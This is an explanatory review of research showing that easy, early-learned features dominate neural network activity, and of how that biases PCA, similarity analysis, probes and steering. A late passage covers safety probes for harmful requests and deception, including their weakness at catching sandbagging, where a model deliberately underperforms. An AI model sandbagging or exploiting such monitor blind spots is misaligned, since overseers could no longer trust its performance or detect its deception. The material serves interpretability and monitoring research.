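# Lampinen, Chan and Hermann on biases in learned feature representations

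## What the paper asks and how it measures a feature's strength

An artificial neural network processes an input in layers of simple units. Each unit takes on a number, its activity, which depends on the activity of the layer before. The pattern of activity that an input produces across a layer's units is that layer's representation of the input. Machine learning researchers study these patterns to find out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, and neuroscientists do much the same with recordings from brains. In their survey of such research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention a 1991 study in which Elman reduced the activity of a simple recurrent network to its main directions of variation and followed it as the network took in a sentence word by word.

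Anyone who works this way needs an assumption about how activity relates to behaviour. A common one is that the more a layer's activity varies with some property of the input, the more that property matters to the system. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), who all worked at Google DeepMind, tested this assumption on networks small enough to control completely in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They posted an early version on 9 May 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper that September.

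Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report several properties of the same input, checked that nearly all of the answers were right, and then measured how much of the variance in the networks' activity each property explained. The shares were very unequal. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give figures for the simplest experiment in *Representation biases*, a later essay addressed mainly to neuroscientists. One property explained over 50% of the variance in a layer and another only around 5%, although the network reported both without error. They write that this casts doubt on the assumption that variance explained is a good proxy for a signal's importance.

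Hermann and Lampinen had come across the effect four years earlier, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They trained small networks on strings of 32 bits. Half the bits carried an easy property, which a single layer can extract, and half carried a hard one, which takes several layers. They compared the networks by which inputs produced similar activity in each. Networks that output both properties looked most like networks that used only the easy one. Networks that had to rely on the hard property did not even resemble one another very closely. This was a side result, from five runs per condition. The study was mostly about which property a network uses when more than one would help, whereas the 2024 paper makes the effect its main subject.

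### Features, computations and roles

Lampinen and colleagues first define their terms, since most of them are used in several senses in the field. They define a feature as an abstract property of the input that is relevant to the task, or formally, the result of applying some function f to the input I. Whether a sentence contains the phrase "to be or not to be" is a feature, and so is whether exactly one of the first and third bits in a string is 1. The features in the experiments are generally ones that the researchers explicitly train the network to report. This is narrower than the usage in much interpretability work, where a "feature" can be any direction in the network's activity that an analysis finds.

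A network's computation is its input–output behaviour, described in terms of features. If an image network outputs the correct shape and colour even for images outside its training data, it computes shape and colour. This definition does not depend on how the network works internally.

A feature's computational role is what it contributes to the output once the network has computed its value. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann give the example of a network that labels sentences through two separate outputs, one for whether the word "cake" occurs and one for whether the sentence is grammatical. Grammaticality is much harder to compute, but the two features play equivalent roles because each, once computed, determines one output.

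The words "once the network has worked out its value" matter here. One could object that a hard feature needs intermediate steps that an easy one does not, so the two do different things in the network as a whole. The authors grant that one could describe it that way, depending on where one draws the line between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. They call their own line a convention and doubt that moving it would fundamentally change the results. This is surely right for the measurements, which do not depend on the label. The word "bias" is easier to challenge, since it suggests that equal shares would have been correct. In the 2025 essay, Lampinen and colleagues reply to this worry that, whatever one calls the differences, they lead to biased conclusions when someone analyses the activity. A representation bias is a difference in strength between features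 that play the same role in the output.

The paper defines the representation of an input, written φ(I), as the pattern of activity across the units in some part of the network, usually one layer. A feature's representation is the portion of that pattern that one can predict from the feature's value. The definition does not require this portion to affect the output. The authors left out this requirement to avoid having to verify it throughout training, but they tested causation separately in one of their networks.

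### Making every feature matter equally

Suppose a network trained on photographs shows strong activity for texture and weak activity for shape. The network may depend more on texture. But texture and shape are correlated in photographs, so part of the apparent response to texture may be a response to shape. Or shape may add little once the network uses texture, in which case weak activity for shape would be expected. Most earlier work on networks' preference for simple features had some version of this problem, because its features all helped to predict a single label and so competed with one another.

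Lampinen and colleagues remove the competition between features. They generate the data themselves and make the features statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Each feature has its own output or, in networks that produce a sequence, its own place in that sequence. A network that does not compute a feature therefore gets that output wrong, however well it does on the others. They train on enough data, and for long enough, that accuracy on a held-out test set exceeds 95% for all features and often reaches 100%. They note the exceptions, which include some tasks about the structure of nested brackets. The test inputs do not appear in training, since a network could otherwise score well on a hard feature by memorising the answers, without computing the feature in the sense defined above.

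In the main experiment, the network receives a string of bits and has to output two features of it. The easy feature is the value of one bit. The hard feature is the parity of four other bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any three of the four bits give no information about the parity, so the network has to combine all four, and a weighted sum of the raw bits cannot compute it. The remaining bits are noise that the network must learn to ignore. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which every unit receives the activity of every unit in the layer before.

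Most of the measurements on these networks come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of the activities in that layer, and the sign of the sum decides between yes and no. Parity and the single bit must therefore both be present in this layer in a form that a weighted sum can recover, though parity takes much more computation to reach that form. If variance tracked a feature's part in the output, we would expect the two features to have about equal shares of the variance in this layer.

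### Variance explained

To measure a feature's strength, the authors record the layer's activity for many inputs and fit a linear regression that predicts the activity of every unit from the value of that one feature. The feature's strength is the share of the layer's total variance that the predictions capture:

R²(f) = 1 − (mean of ‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖²) / (mean of ‖φ(I)‖²)

Here φ(I) is the list of activities that input I produces, one number per unit, after subtraction of each unit's average over the dataset. The feature's value for that input is f(I), and W holds the regression weights, so that W f(I) is the best linear guess at the whole pattern for someone who knows the feature's value and nothing else about the input. The double bars with the exponent stand for squared length, the sum of the squares over all units. The numerator is thus the average squared error of the guess, and the denominator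 is the total variance of the layer. (In the paper's own formula the average stands outside the whole fraction, but the authors describe the denominator as the variance across all inputs in the dataset, and the version here follows that description.)

For a feature with only two values, the regression predicts the average activity pattern of the inputs that share each value. If the two values are equally common and their average patterns are a distance d apart, the feature explains a variance of d²/4. A feature is therefore strong if the activity changes a lot when the feature does.

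An R² of 1 means that the feature's value completely determines the activity, and an R² of 0 means that it predicts the activity no better than the overall average does. The authors fit the weights on the validation set and compute the errors on the test set, so R² can fall slightly below zero when a relation in the validation set doesn't hold in the test set. When they track a feature through training, they divide by the total variance at the end of training instead of the current variance, which puts all the time points on one scale.

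Because the features are independent, their shares of variance can also be added up. If two features were correlated, separate regressions could both count the same variance. The shares need not add up to 100%. As Lampinen and colleagues point out in the 2025 essay, all but two dimensions of the penultimate layer in an MLP with two outputs must be irrelevant to behaviour, so a layer can vary a good deal in ways that never affect the output.

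### Predicting activity and reading it out

The regression predicts the activity from the feature. Neuroscientists call this an encoding model. An encoding model can also use the activity of another system as its input, as when researchers predict brain recordings from a network's activity. A probe is a classifier that does the reverse, predicting the feature from the activity. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) discusses both tools for brain data, where a probe is usually called a decoder. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activities and applies a threshold. If it succeeds on fresh data, the layer contains the information in a form that a later stage could extract in the same way.

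A later stage of a network may not use a feature that can be read from an earlier one. Hermann and Lampinen could read an object's colour perfectly from a late layer of an untrained image network. The 2024 design largely removes this uncertainty because the network itself outputs every feature.

The two directions can give very different impressions of the same layer. The following example is this reference's own and does not come from the paper. Let the activity of a layer be

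3e·u + 1h·v

where e and h are independent features, each of them +1 or −1 with equal probability, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of possible activity patterns. The average activity is zero. The variance along u is 3² = 9 and the variance along v is 1² = 1, which makes 10 in total. The best prediction from e alone is 3e·u. It misses by h·v, whose squared length is always 1, so R² for e is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. The best prediction from h alone is h·v. It misses by 3e·u, with a squared length of 9, and R² for h is 1 − 9/10, or 10%.

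A linear readout, by contrast, recovers both features exactly. The component of the activity along u, divided by 3, is e, and the component along v is h. A network whose outputs depended equally on e and h could use this layer without error, and a probe would score 100% on each feature.

The directions also don't have to coincide with single units. If there are two units, and u and v lie along the diagonals between them, the first unit's activity is (3e + h)/√2 and the second's is (3e − h)/√2. Each unit mostly follows e, but their sum depends only on e and their difference only on h.

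The discrepancy arises because a readout can make up for a small signal with larger weights. If equal amounts of random noise were added to both directions, h would become unreadable well before e did. But these ordinary networks produce the same activity every time they receive the same input, so a signal's small size does not limit the readout's accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure of strength in these experiments because it is at or near 100% for every feature. The probe's weights are a poor measure too, since the weaker feature in the example needs the larger weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also describe a case in brain imaging where a decoder gives substantial weight to a channel that carries no information about the stimulus, because that channel helps cancel the noise in another.

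### Methods that start from the activity

Probing also requires researchers to decide beforehand which property to look for, which Belinkov (2021) lists among the method's shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. An encoding regression that starts from features has the same limitation. Researchers use other tools to find out what a layer contains without naming it first, or to compare two systems as wholes.

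Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a layer's activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few directions to make a plot or a simplified version of the network.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by tabulating, for each system, the distance between its activity patterns for every pair of inputs, and then correlating the two tables. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* because a model's units have no obvious counterparts among the channels of a brain recording, whereas distance tables for the same inputs can be compared directly.

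A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Analysts treat the active directions as candidate features. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activity while keeping the number of active directions low. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this error is a distance in activity space and does not directly measure whether a readout could still recover a given feature. In the example above, an autoencoder that dropped h would lose a tenth of the variance.

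## Controlled experiments: which features take up more variance

The network in the main experiment has four hidden layers, of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Lampinen and colleagues trained it on 4,096 strings of bits with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a basic training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They repeated the run from 10 random starting points, or seeds. The length of the strings is unclear, since the main text gives 32 bits and an appendix gives 64. According to the appendix, four bits redundantly carried the value of the easy feature in the main runs, to match the four bits that go into the parity. A check with a single bit gave a slightly smaller gap and the same overall pattern.

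The networks ended with perfect test accuracy on both features in the runs where the easy feature explained over 50% of the penultimate layer's variance and the parity feature explained about 5%.

Even before training, a linear readout from the penultimate layer recovers the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy, because random weights preserve usable information about the input bits through the layers. The network's own output for this feature reaches near-perfect accuracy almost as soon as training begins, but the feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the parity is improving fastest. Learning the parity widened the easy feature's lead in variance, whereas simple competition for a fixed amount of room would have reduced the easy feature's variance. Lampinen and colleagues call this a "cooperative" pressure but do not explain where it comes from.

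Lampinen, Chan and Hermann saw the same thing in single units when they followed all 64 units of the penultimate layer through one run. The units that ended with the strongest parity signal had mostly started with the strongest easy signal, and their easy signal grew as they learned parity. Most of them still varied more with the easy feature at the end. A few units that were somewhat selective for the hard inputs from the start became more selective for them.

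The hard feature also depends on fewer units. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann rescaled every unit to the same variance, fitted a linear classifier for each feature and measured how evenly its weights were spread over the layer. The weights were more concentrated for harder features, even in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also trained networks on 128 datasets, each with four features drawn from five levels of difficulty. Adding easy features reduced the variance taken up by harder ones, while adding hard features increased the variance taken up by easier ones. Features of medium difficulty, such as the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, increased the variance of easier features and reduced that of features equally hard or harder. However, the datasets were small, and the networks generalised reliably on the hardest feature only when the other three were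 all linear. Some features may therefore have taken up less variance because the networks had not fully learned them.

### Learning order and the many ways to encode parity

Networks learn easy features earlier, so the main experiment cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order. Lampinen and colleagues separated them by training networks on one feature until it converged and only then adding the other. Training on the easy feature first changed almost nothing, as expected, since networks normally learn it first. Training on the harder parity feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it. Parity accounted for more of the variance at the start of the second phase, but the easy feature quickly overtook it.

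Another possible cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. Hermann and Lampinen's *Supplementary Material for “What shapes feature representations?”* (2020) works through the case of XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Consider two tiny networks with two hidden units each:

- In one network, a unit computes AND (both bits are 1) and the other computes OR (at least one is). XOR is OR minus AND.
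- In the other, a unit is active when only the first bit is 1 and its partner when only the second is. XOR is their sum.

Both networks give the correct output for every input. But the AND/OR network gives 01 and 10 the same hidden pattern and distinguishes 00 from 11, while the other network gives 00 and 11 the same pattern and distinguishes 01 from 10. The distances between hidden patterns in one network have a correlation of −0.8 with those in the other. Each network discards a distinction that the other preserves, so no transformation can fully recover either code from the other. By contrast, the natural ways of encoding a single bit are all linear transformations of one another.

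Such codes affect variance explained because they also vary in ways that the feature's value doesn't capture. If the four inputs are equally common, the value of XOR explains only a third of the hidden variance in either of these tiny networks. The other two thirds comes from differences between inputs with the same XOR value. Those differences are part of how the networks compute XOR, but a regression on XOR's value misses them.

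Lampinen and colleagues replaced the hard feature's value in the regression with the full pattern of the four bits behind it. Each of the 16 possible patterns gets its own indicator, which is 1 when the pattern occurs and 0 otherwise, so the regression can predict a separate average activity for each pattern. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the regression captures every way of encoding the parity that does not mix in other inputs. The easy feature does not need this change because its value already contains everything about the bits it depends on.

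Neither correction closed the gap alone. When networks learned both features together, a large gap remained even with all 16 patterns in the regression. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained the parity first and also used all the patterns, the gap vanished, and in some variants with other hard features the bias slightly favored the hard feature. They conclude that the easy feature dominates both because the hard one is learned later and because it can be encoded in more ways.

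The conclusion is plausible, but the pattern regression is a generous measure of the hard feature's share of variance. It counts all variance that depends on the feature's four bits, whether or not that variance helps to compute parity. In the paper's own curves, the 16 patterns already explain more variance than the easy feature does before any training, when the network has learned nothing about parity. Equal shares on this measure therefore do not imply that parity itself takes up as much variance as the easy feature. In the 2025 essay, Lampinen and colleagues state the conclusion a little more cautiously, writing that the two factors explain "most of" the bias.

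Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence on learning order in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. They trained 10 copies of a small network to predict properties of 350 animals, with the properties grouped into 36 classes that served as separate tasks. They then silenced combinations of units in the layer that encodes the current task to work out which units each task depended on. Tasks that the network learned earlier depended on more units, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.75 on two versions of the measure. Learning order correlated less strongly with the total activity for each task, at 0.57. Unlike measuring variance explained, silencing units tests which units the network needs. But Nam and colleagues did not control the order of learning, so the early tasks may also have been easier.

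### Frequency, output position and the number of answers

If learning order matters, other things that speed up learning, such as a feature occurring more often, should produce a similar bias. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on datasets with a common and a rare version of each feature. The common versions took up more variance, even though accuracy was perfect and error very low on both versions.

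For sequences the authors used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Theirs had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which produces the answers one after another, with four layers in each. The inputs were strings of 40 letters, divided into eight chunks. The network had to report one feature per chunk:

- whether the chunk's first one, two, three or four letters matched a target exactly (four features);
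- whether all but one of two, three or four letters matched (three features);
- whether the number of matches among four letters was odd (one feature).

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained on 128 such datasets, each with the features in a random order. In the last decoder layer, simpler features explained more variance than complex ones, and features that the network output early explained more than those it output late. They measured each feature just as the decoder was about to output it, so the bias appeared even though the features weren't sharing a single pattern of activity, as they do in the perceptron. In the last encoder layer, output position had little effect and no single feature explained much of the variance. Complex features again explained less than simple ones, but features that involved more letters generally explained more.

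Learning order has a weaker effect in these transformers than in the perceptrons. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann added the features one at a time, the ranking in the encoder hardly changed after the first few. They suggest that the encoder's early solution may already be good enough for the later features.

Features with more possible values also tend to take up more variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann generated English sentences from a small grammar, with either nested clauses or clauses in sequence, and trained transformers from 32 seeds to report properties of each sentence. In the last decoder layer, the identity of the nouns explained far more variance than whether they were singular or plural. The sentence's emotional tone, with three possible values, explained more than its tense, with two. The researchers find this reasonable in retrospect, because each possible answer has its own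 output unit. The effect may not belong with the other biases, since a layer needs more distinct patterns to keep many nouns apart than to separate singular from plural.

### When the encoder and the decoder disagree

In the same sentence experiment, the sentence's structure, a fairly abstract property, accounted for most of the explained variance in the last encoder layer. Strings of nested brackets produced an even clearer split. The network received balanced strings with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. It output the type of the first bracket, the type of the first bracket at the deepest level, the maximum depth, the number of outermost brackets and the largest number of brackets directly inside another pair. The type of the first bracket, which can be identified without processing the string's structure, explained by far the most variance in the last decoder layer,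 while maximum depth explained the most in the encoder.

These results are less clean than the others. Several of the bracket features are correlated with string length, which Lampinen, Chan and Hermann had to control for, and the networks did not reach perfect accuracy on all of the features. They found no clear link between a feature's accuracy and its variance, but accuracy varied so little across runs that they might have missed one. Still, the ranking of features by variance in the encoder is almost the reverse of the ranking in the decoder.

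### Exceptions and reversals

The most striking exception comes from image networks. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects, each with one of 10 colours, 10 textures and 10 shapes. They trained two kinds of network to classify all three properties, using 32 random seeds for each kind. One was a plain convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The other was a ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections that add a layer's input to its output, so that information can bypass the layer.

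Both kinds of network learned colour first and shape last. Colour is the easiest property because a single pixel of the object reveals it. (The ranking of difficulty depends on the images. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen found texture harder than shape to read from untrained networks, but their textures were more complicated and randomly rotated.) In the plain networks, as the earlier experiments would suggest, colour took up much more variance than the other features in the last pooling layer, where the network summarises the image, and had a smaller lead in the penultimate layer. In the ResNets, shape soon overtook colour and ended far ahead, although the networks learned it last.

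Neither learning order nor simplicity correctly predicts which feature takes up more variance here. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann suggest that residual connections may favour properties, such as shape, that a network has to gather from a large area. The transformer encoders, which also have residual connections, favoured features that spanned more of the input too. But perceptrons with residual connections showed the usual bias towards easy features, so the connections cannot fully explain the result.

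The ResNets' preference for shape also depended on the details of the task. In another experiment, each image contained three objects, and the network had to classify one of them and report whether the other two matched in colour, texture and shape. All answers were binary. Both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape, and the properties of one object over relations between two, though the differences were very weak by the penultimate layer. To find out what had changed for the ResNets, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann altered the original task in steps. Binary answers alone weakened the preference for shape but did not remove it. When they also added two distractor objects that the network could ignore, the preference flipped to colour and texture, even though the shapes themselves were the same.

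Dropout, a common training technique, also reversed the bias in some cases. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Without dropout, every training procedure tested on the perceptrons produced a large gap in favour of the easy feature. SGD and a variant called AdaGrad still did so with dropout. But under Adam, a widely used procedure that adapts the step size for each weight, and under most of the others, moderate dropout gave a slight bias towards the hard feature once training had fully converged. The 2025 essay omits this case when it states that the biases "generally persist" under dropout.

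Lampinen, Chan and Hermann argue that the reversal should matter little in practice. It appeared only at convergence, and the easy feature still dominated when the networks were already 90–95% accurate on the hard one. Developers of large models rarely train to complete convergence, and the letter-string transformers trained with dropout kept their biases even when accuracy was above 99%. The transformer result is direct evidence, though from small models. The claim that large models resemble perceptrons at an earlier stage of training is an extrapolation.

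Other choices changed only the size of the gap. Deeper perceptrons had larger gaps, smaller initial weights led to somewhat larger gaps, and width had little effect. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, shows in a simple setting that an early advantage from the initial weights can last to the end of training. Wang changed the relative scale of each unit's input and output weights without changing what the network initially computed, and this decided which units learned a feature. A unit that learns the target early removes the error that would have driven the others to learn it. Wang did not measure how variance is divided among features.

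The nonlinearity, the function each unit applies to its summed input, also made a small difference. Gaps were slightly smaller with tanh, an S-shaped function, than with the main experiment's rectifier, which passes positive values and nearly blocks negative ones. This agrees with Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, who found that tanh networks tend to reflect output structure and rectifier networks retain more input structure. The easy and hard features have the same output structure and differ only in how they relate to the inputs.

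### Limits of the design

All of these networks are tiny by current standards. Width had no effect on the biases but depth did, and Lampinen, Chan and Hermann accept that larger models could have qualitatively different biases. Related work gives some reason to expect scale to matter. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained perceptrons of different widths first on images with random labels and then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks never caught up with equally narrow ones that had started on the correct labels, whereas in wide networks the order made almost no difference. Language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, whose training data grew with model size, remained sensitive to what they were trained on first. These results suggest that the effects of learning order depend on how much spare capacity a network has for its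 data. They do not show that representation bias shrinks with width, because Harwani and Zheng measured performance rather than variance explained.

The tasks are synthetic, and most use features that are independent by construction, whereas real data has many entangled properties. To support their findings beyond synthetic data, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann cite *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Bethune and colleagues, 2024), which reports compatible patterns in a network trained on photographs. The tasks also all involve classification, and networks that output continuous quantities may learn features differently. Language models can also reorganise their representations to suit the context, which these tasks hardly require.

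Finally, the measurements are linear. Even the regression on all 16 patterns would miss a code that mixed the four relevant bits with the noise bits. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the linear analyses account for most of the variance, and that changing the activity along the directions those analyses identify changes the outputs as expected. But in the main experiment, the two features' values leave up to about 45% of the penultimate layer's variance unexplained, and some of that variance could still be part of the parity computation.

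## What the bias does to PCA, similarity analysis, probes and steering

Researchers rarely compute how much variance a single feature explains, so a bias in that variance matters mainly because it affects the methods they do use. Lampinen and colleagues applied several of these methods to their small networks. They note that some of the effects follow mathematically from unequal variances, while they only observed others.

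### Principal components and simplified networks

PCA ranks directions by variance, so a feature that explains little variance ranks low. Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of this by keeping only the top few components of one perceptron's activity and computing the network's outputs from them. With two components, accuracy on the easy feature was still perfect, but accuracy on the parity feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the top components instead, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

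Plots of activity usually show two components. In such a plot of a network from the main experiment, the inputs form clusters according to the easy feature, with both values of the parity mixed inside each. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann then trained networks on one parity feature together with one to four easy features. With one easy feature, the parity separated along the third component. Each further easy feature pushed it back by one, to the sixth component with four easy features. (They were surprised that a single easy feature took up two components when one would have been enough.)

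They also tried t-SNE, a nonlinear method that makes a two-dimensional map in which inputs with similar activity stay close together. When there were few easy features, parity was easier to see in these maps than in the first few principal components. With four easy features, the map still split into clear clusters, but without labels it would have been hard to tell that parity separated many of them. Extrapolating from networks with at most five outputs, the authors expect complex features to be "entirely swamped" in networks that use hundreds or thousands of features.

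A cutoff on explained variance can still remove a feature that the system outputs without error. In the earlier example, the activity is 3e·u + 1h·v, and the two features explain 90% and 10% of the variance. An analyst who keeps enough components to cover 90% keeps only u and loses h completely.

Something like this may have happened in an earlier study of transformers that Lampinen co-authored, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained two-layer networks to continue strings of nested brackets. A transformer selects which earlier positions to use by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The researchers projected the second layer's queries and keys onto their few strongest directions and checked whether the simplified network still made the same predictions as the original. Four dimensions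 were enough for almost 100% agreement on bracket structures that had occurred in training. On new structures, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. At nesting depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training maximum of 10, the original still succeeded, but the simplified network did poorly with eight dimensions.

The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions between depths. (Odd or even depth is an easy property here, unlike the parity in the perceptrons. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so a network can read it off the position in the string.)

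Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer networks trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying a single attention head cut agreement on those predictions to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no visible gap.

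They offer two explanations. The strongest directions came from training data and may have lacked what the new data required. Alternatively, the features needed for the harder cases may have been present but explained little variance, and they cite the results of Lampinen, Chan and Hermann for this explanation. Lampinen and colleagues say that their results "hint at a possible basis" for the gap. Neither group measured how much variance the lost features explained in these transformers, so the link remains a hypothesis.

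### Similarity analysis

RSA correlates tables of distances, and each feature contributes to those distances in proportion to its variance. The two-feature example has four possible inputs, one for each combination of e and h, and therefore six pairs. Two pairs differ only in h, two only in e, and two in both. The table gives the squared distances for four systems.

| The two inputs differ in | 3e·u + 1h·v | e·u only | h·v only | e·u + h·v |
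|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| e | 36 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| both | 40 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first system's Pearson correlation with the system that represents only e is 0.995. Its correlation with the system that represents only h is −0.41, only slightly above the −0.5 between two systems that share no feature. If the two features had equal variance, as in the last column, both correlations would be 0.5. The negative values arise because there are so few inputs. With many inputs for each combination, the correlations approach 0.99 and 0.11, compared with 0.71 for equal variances. In both cases, the first system appears to represent almost nothing but e, even if its outputs depend equally on both features.

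Trained networks behave much like this, as Hermann and Lampinen noticed in 2020. For the 2024 paper, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained perceptrons on many pairs of features, with five seeds per pair, and compared all the networks. Two networks that both computed parities looked less like each other than like networks that computed only simple linear features. Networks with the same two tasks should have looked most alike, followed by networks with one task in common.

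Unequal variance alone cannot explain this last result. If two networks encoded their parities in the same way, their distance tables would match even if the parities took up little variance. The networks must also have encoded the parities differently, as the two small XOR networks described earlier did. A low RSA score between two systems is therefore weak evidence that they compute different things, and a high score can come from the easy features alone.

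### Probes and new classifiers

The bias has little effect on a probe trained on labels for the hard feature, because parity can be decoded from the penultimate layer, as it is when the network computes its own outputs. The bias therefore mainly makes it harder to find features that researchers haven't thought to probe for.

Methods that search without labels are more exposed to the bias. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examines methods that try to find what a language model knows by looking for directions that behave consistently, for instance by giving opposite answers to a statement and its negation. It proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition of one leading method. In the paper's experiments, the methods picked out whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activity, which was often not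 knowledge.

Labelled probes can also favour strong features because of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that researchers add to keep a probe from fitting noise. A weak feature needs large weights, so the penalty hits it harder. Ridge regression, a common version, adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the average squared error. Along a principal direction with variance s², it multiplies the ordinary prediction by

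s² / (s² + λ)

With λ = 1, the factor in the example is 9/10 for e and 1/2 for h. This is standard algebra, not a finding of the 2024 paper. The shrinkage does no harm to a probe that only has to decide between two values of h, because 0.5h has the same sign as h. It matters when the label depends on both features. If the target is the average of e and h, ordinary regression gives them equal influence, whereas ridge regression predicts 0.45e + 0.25h, which has the same sign as e whenever the two features differ.

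Lampinen and colleagues found a related preference when they fitted new linear and nonlinear classifiers to the activity of trained perceptrons. In the classifiers' training data, the easy and the hard feature predicted the label equally well, though imperfectly. The researchers then tested the classifiers on data in which only one of the features still predicted the label. The classifiers relied equally on both features when both had been weak predictors in training, but increasingly favoured the easy one as the features became more predictive. This is probably because combining two unreliable features helps a classifier, but a second feature adds little when the first already predicts the label almost perfectly.

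This could matter for probes that monitor language models, because training data for a concept such as deception usually contain other properties that go along with it. Several recent studies report that probes rely on such properties. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was above 98% on data of the same kind, but between 0% and 43% on two unseen collections of harmful requests. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with harmless words but kept the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed most of these requests as harmful. Paraphrasing the harmless requests raised accuracy back to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned how harmful requests tend to be phrased.

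*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured the effect of a correlated property more directly, by varying how strongly gender labels in the training data correlated with whether a text concerned professions or traits. On balanced test data, the probe's AUC fell from 0.699 without the correlation to 0.615 with a strong one. (AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Truth probes have the same weakness. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 16 models, standard two-way probes found directions that only partly reflected truth and were mixed up with spurious correlations.

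The study closest to the question of variance is *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026). Yoo and Skapars trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the probe's AUC was only 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 using just the 100 strongest principal components of the role-playing data, so those components did contain information that could be used to detect sandbagging.

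Yoo and Skapars then used labelled sandbagging examples to choose the components that transferred best, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-playing. About 14 components gave an AUC of 0.832. The same number chosen by variance did far worse, so a component's variance was a poor guide to its usefulness. According to a language model's descriptions of the components, the original probe relied on surface features of the role-playing data, but the researchers did not test those descriptions by changing the activity.

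None of these studies tests the classifier result directly, because none both measures how much variance the competing features explain and establishes that the language model uses them equally. A probe may pick up a way of phrasing requests because the phrasing explains a lot of variance, or because it predicts the training labels better than harmfulness does.

### Steering

Steering means changing a network's activity during a run to change its output. Lampinen and colleagues subtracted the average activity pattern for inputs without a feature from the average pattern for inputs with it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference vector for every test input. The vector for the easy feature could flip all of the network's answers about that feature without changing any about the parity. The parity vector flipped the parity answers with a much smaller push than the easy feature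 needed, and it changed the easy answers only when the push was extremely large.

The authors present this as evidence that the patterns found by regression cause the outputs. It is evidence, but at the penultimate layer much of the result follows from algebra. Each output is a weighted sum of that layer's activities, so adding a vector shifts the sum by the same amount for every input. If the network answers correctly, the sum for the parity is higher on average when the parity is 1 than when it is 0. Adding the difference vector must therefore raise the sum, and adding a large enough multiple of it must change every answer of 0 to 1. The easy feature's sum should barely change on average, because the features are independent. The same experiment in an earlier layer, where nonlinear steps still follow, would have been a harder test.

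Changing a feature that carries more variance takes a larger push. In the worked example, changing e from −1 to +1 moves the activity by a distance of 6, and changing h moves it by 2. Steering vectors of one fixed length will therefore affect weak features more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann add that strong and weak features could also differ in how robust they are to disturbances.

### Interventions as a check on analysis

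Experiments that change a network's activity establish more than correlations do, and many researchers treat them as the remedy for misleading analyses. Lampinen and colleagues agree that these experiments are essential but point out that researchers must first choose what to change. Researchers often find candidates through PCA, regression or a search for strongly responding units, so the experiments leave out features that these tools miss. They can also draw candidates from prior ideas about how a network ought to solve a task, but those ideas can be incomplete too.

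A successful intervention can also hide a second cause. Suppose two signals in a network both influence an answer, and a researcher makes a large change to the stronger one. The answer flips regardless of the weaker signal, so the researcher may conclude that the stronger signal is the whole mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues discuss this problem, known as causal preemption, in the 2025 essay.

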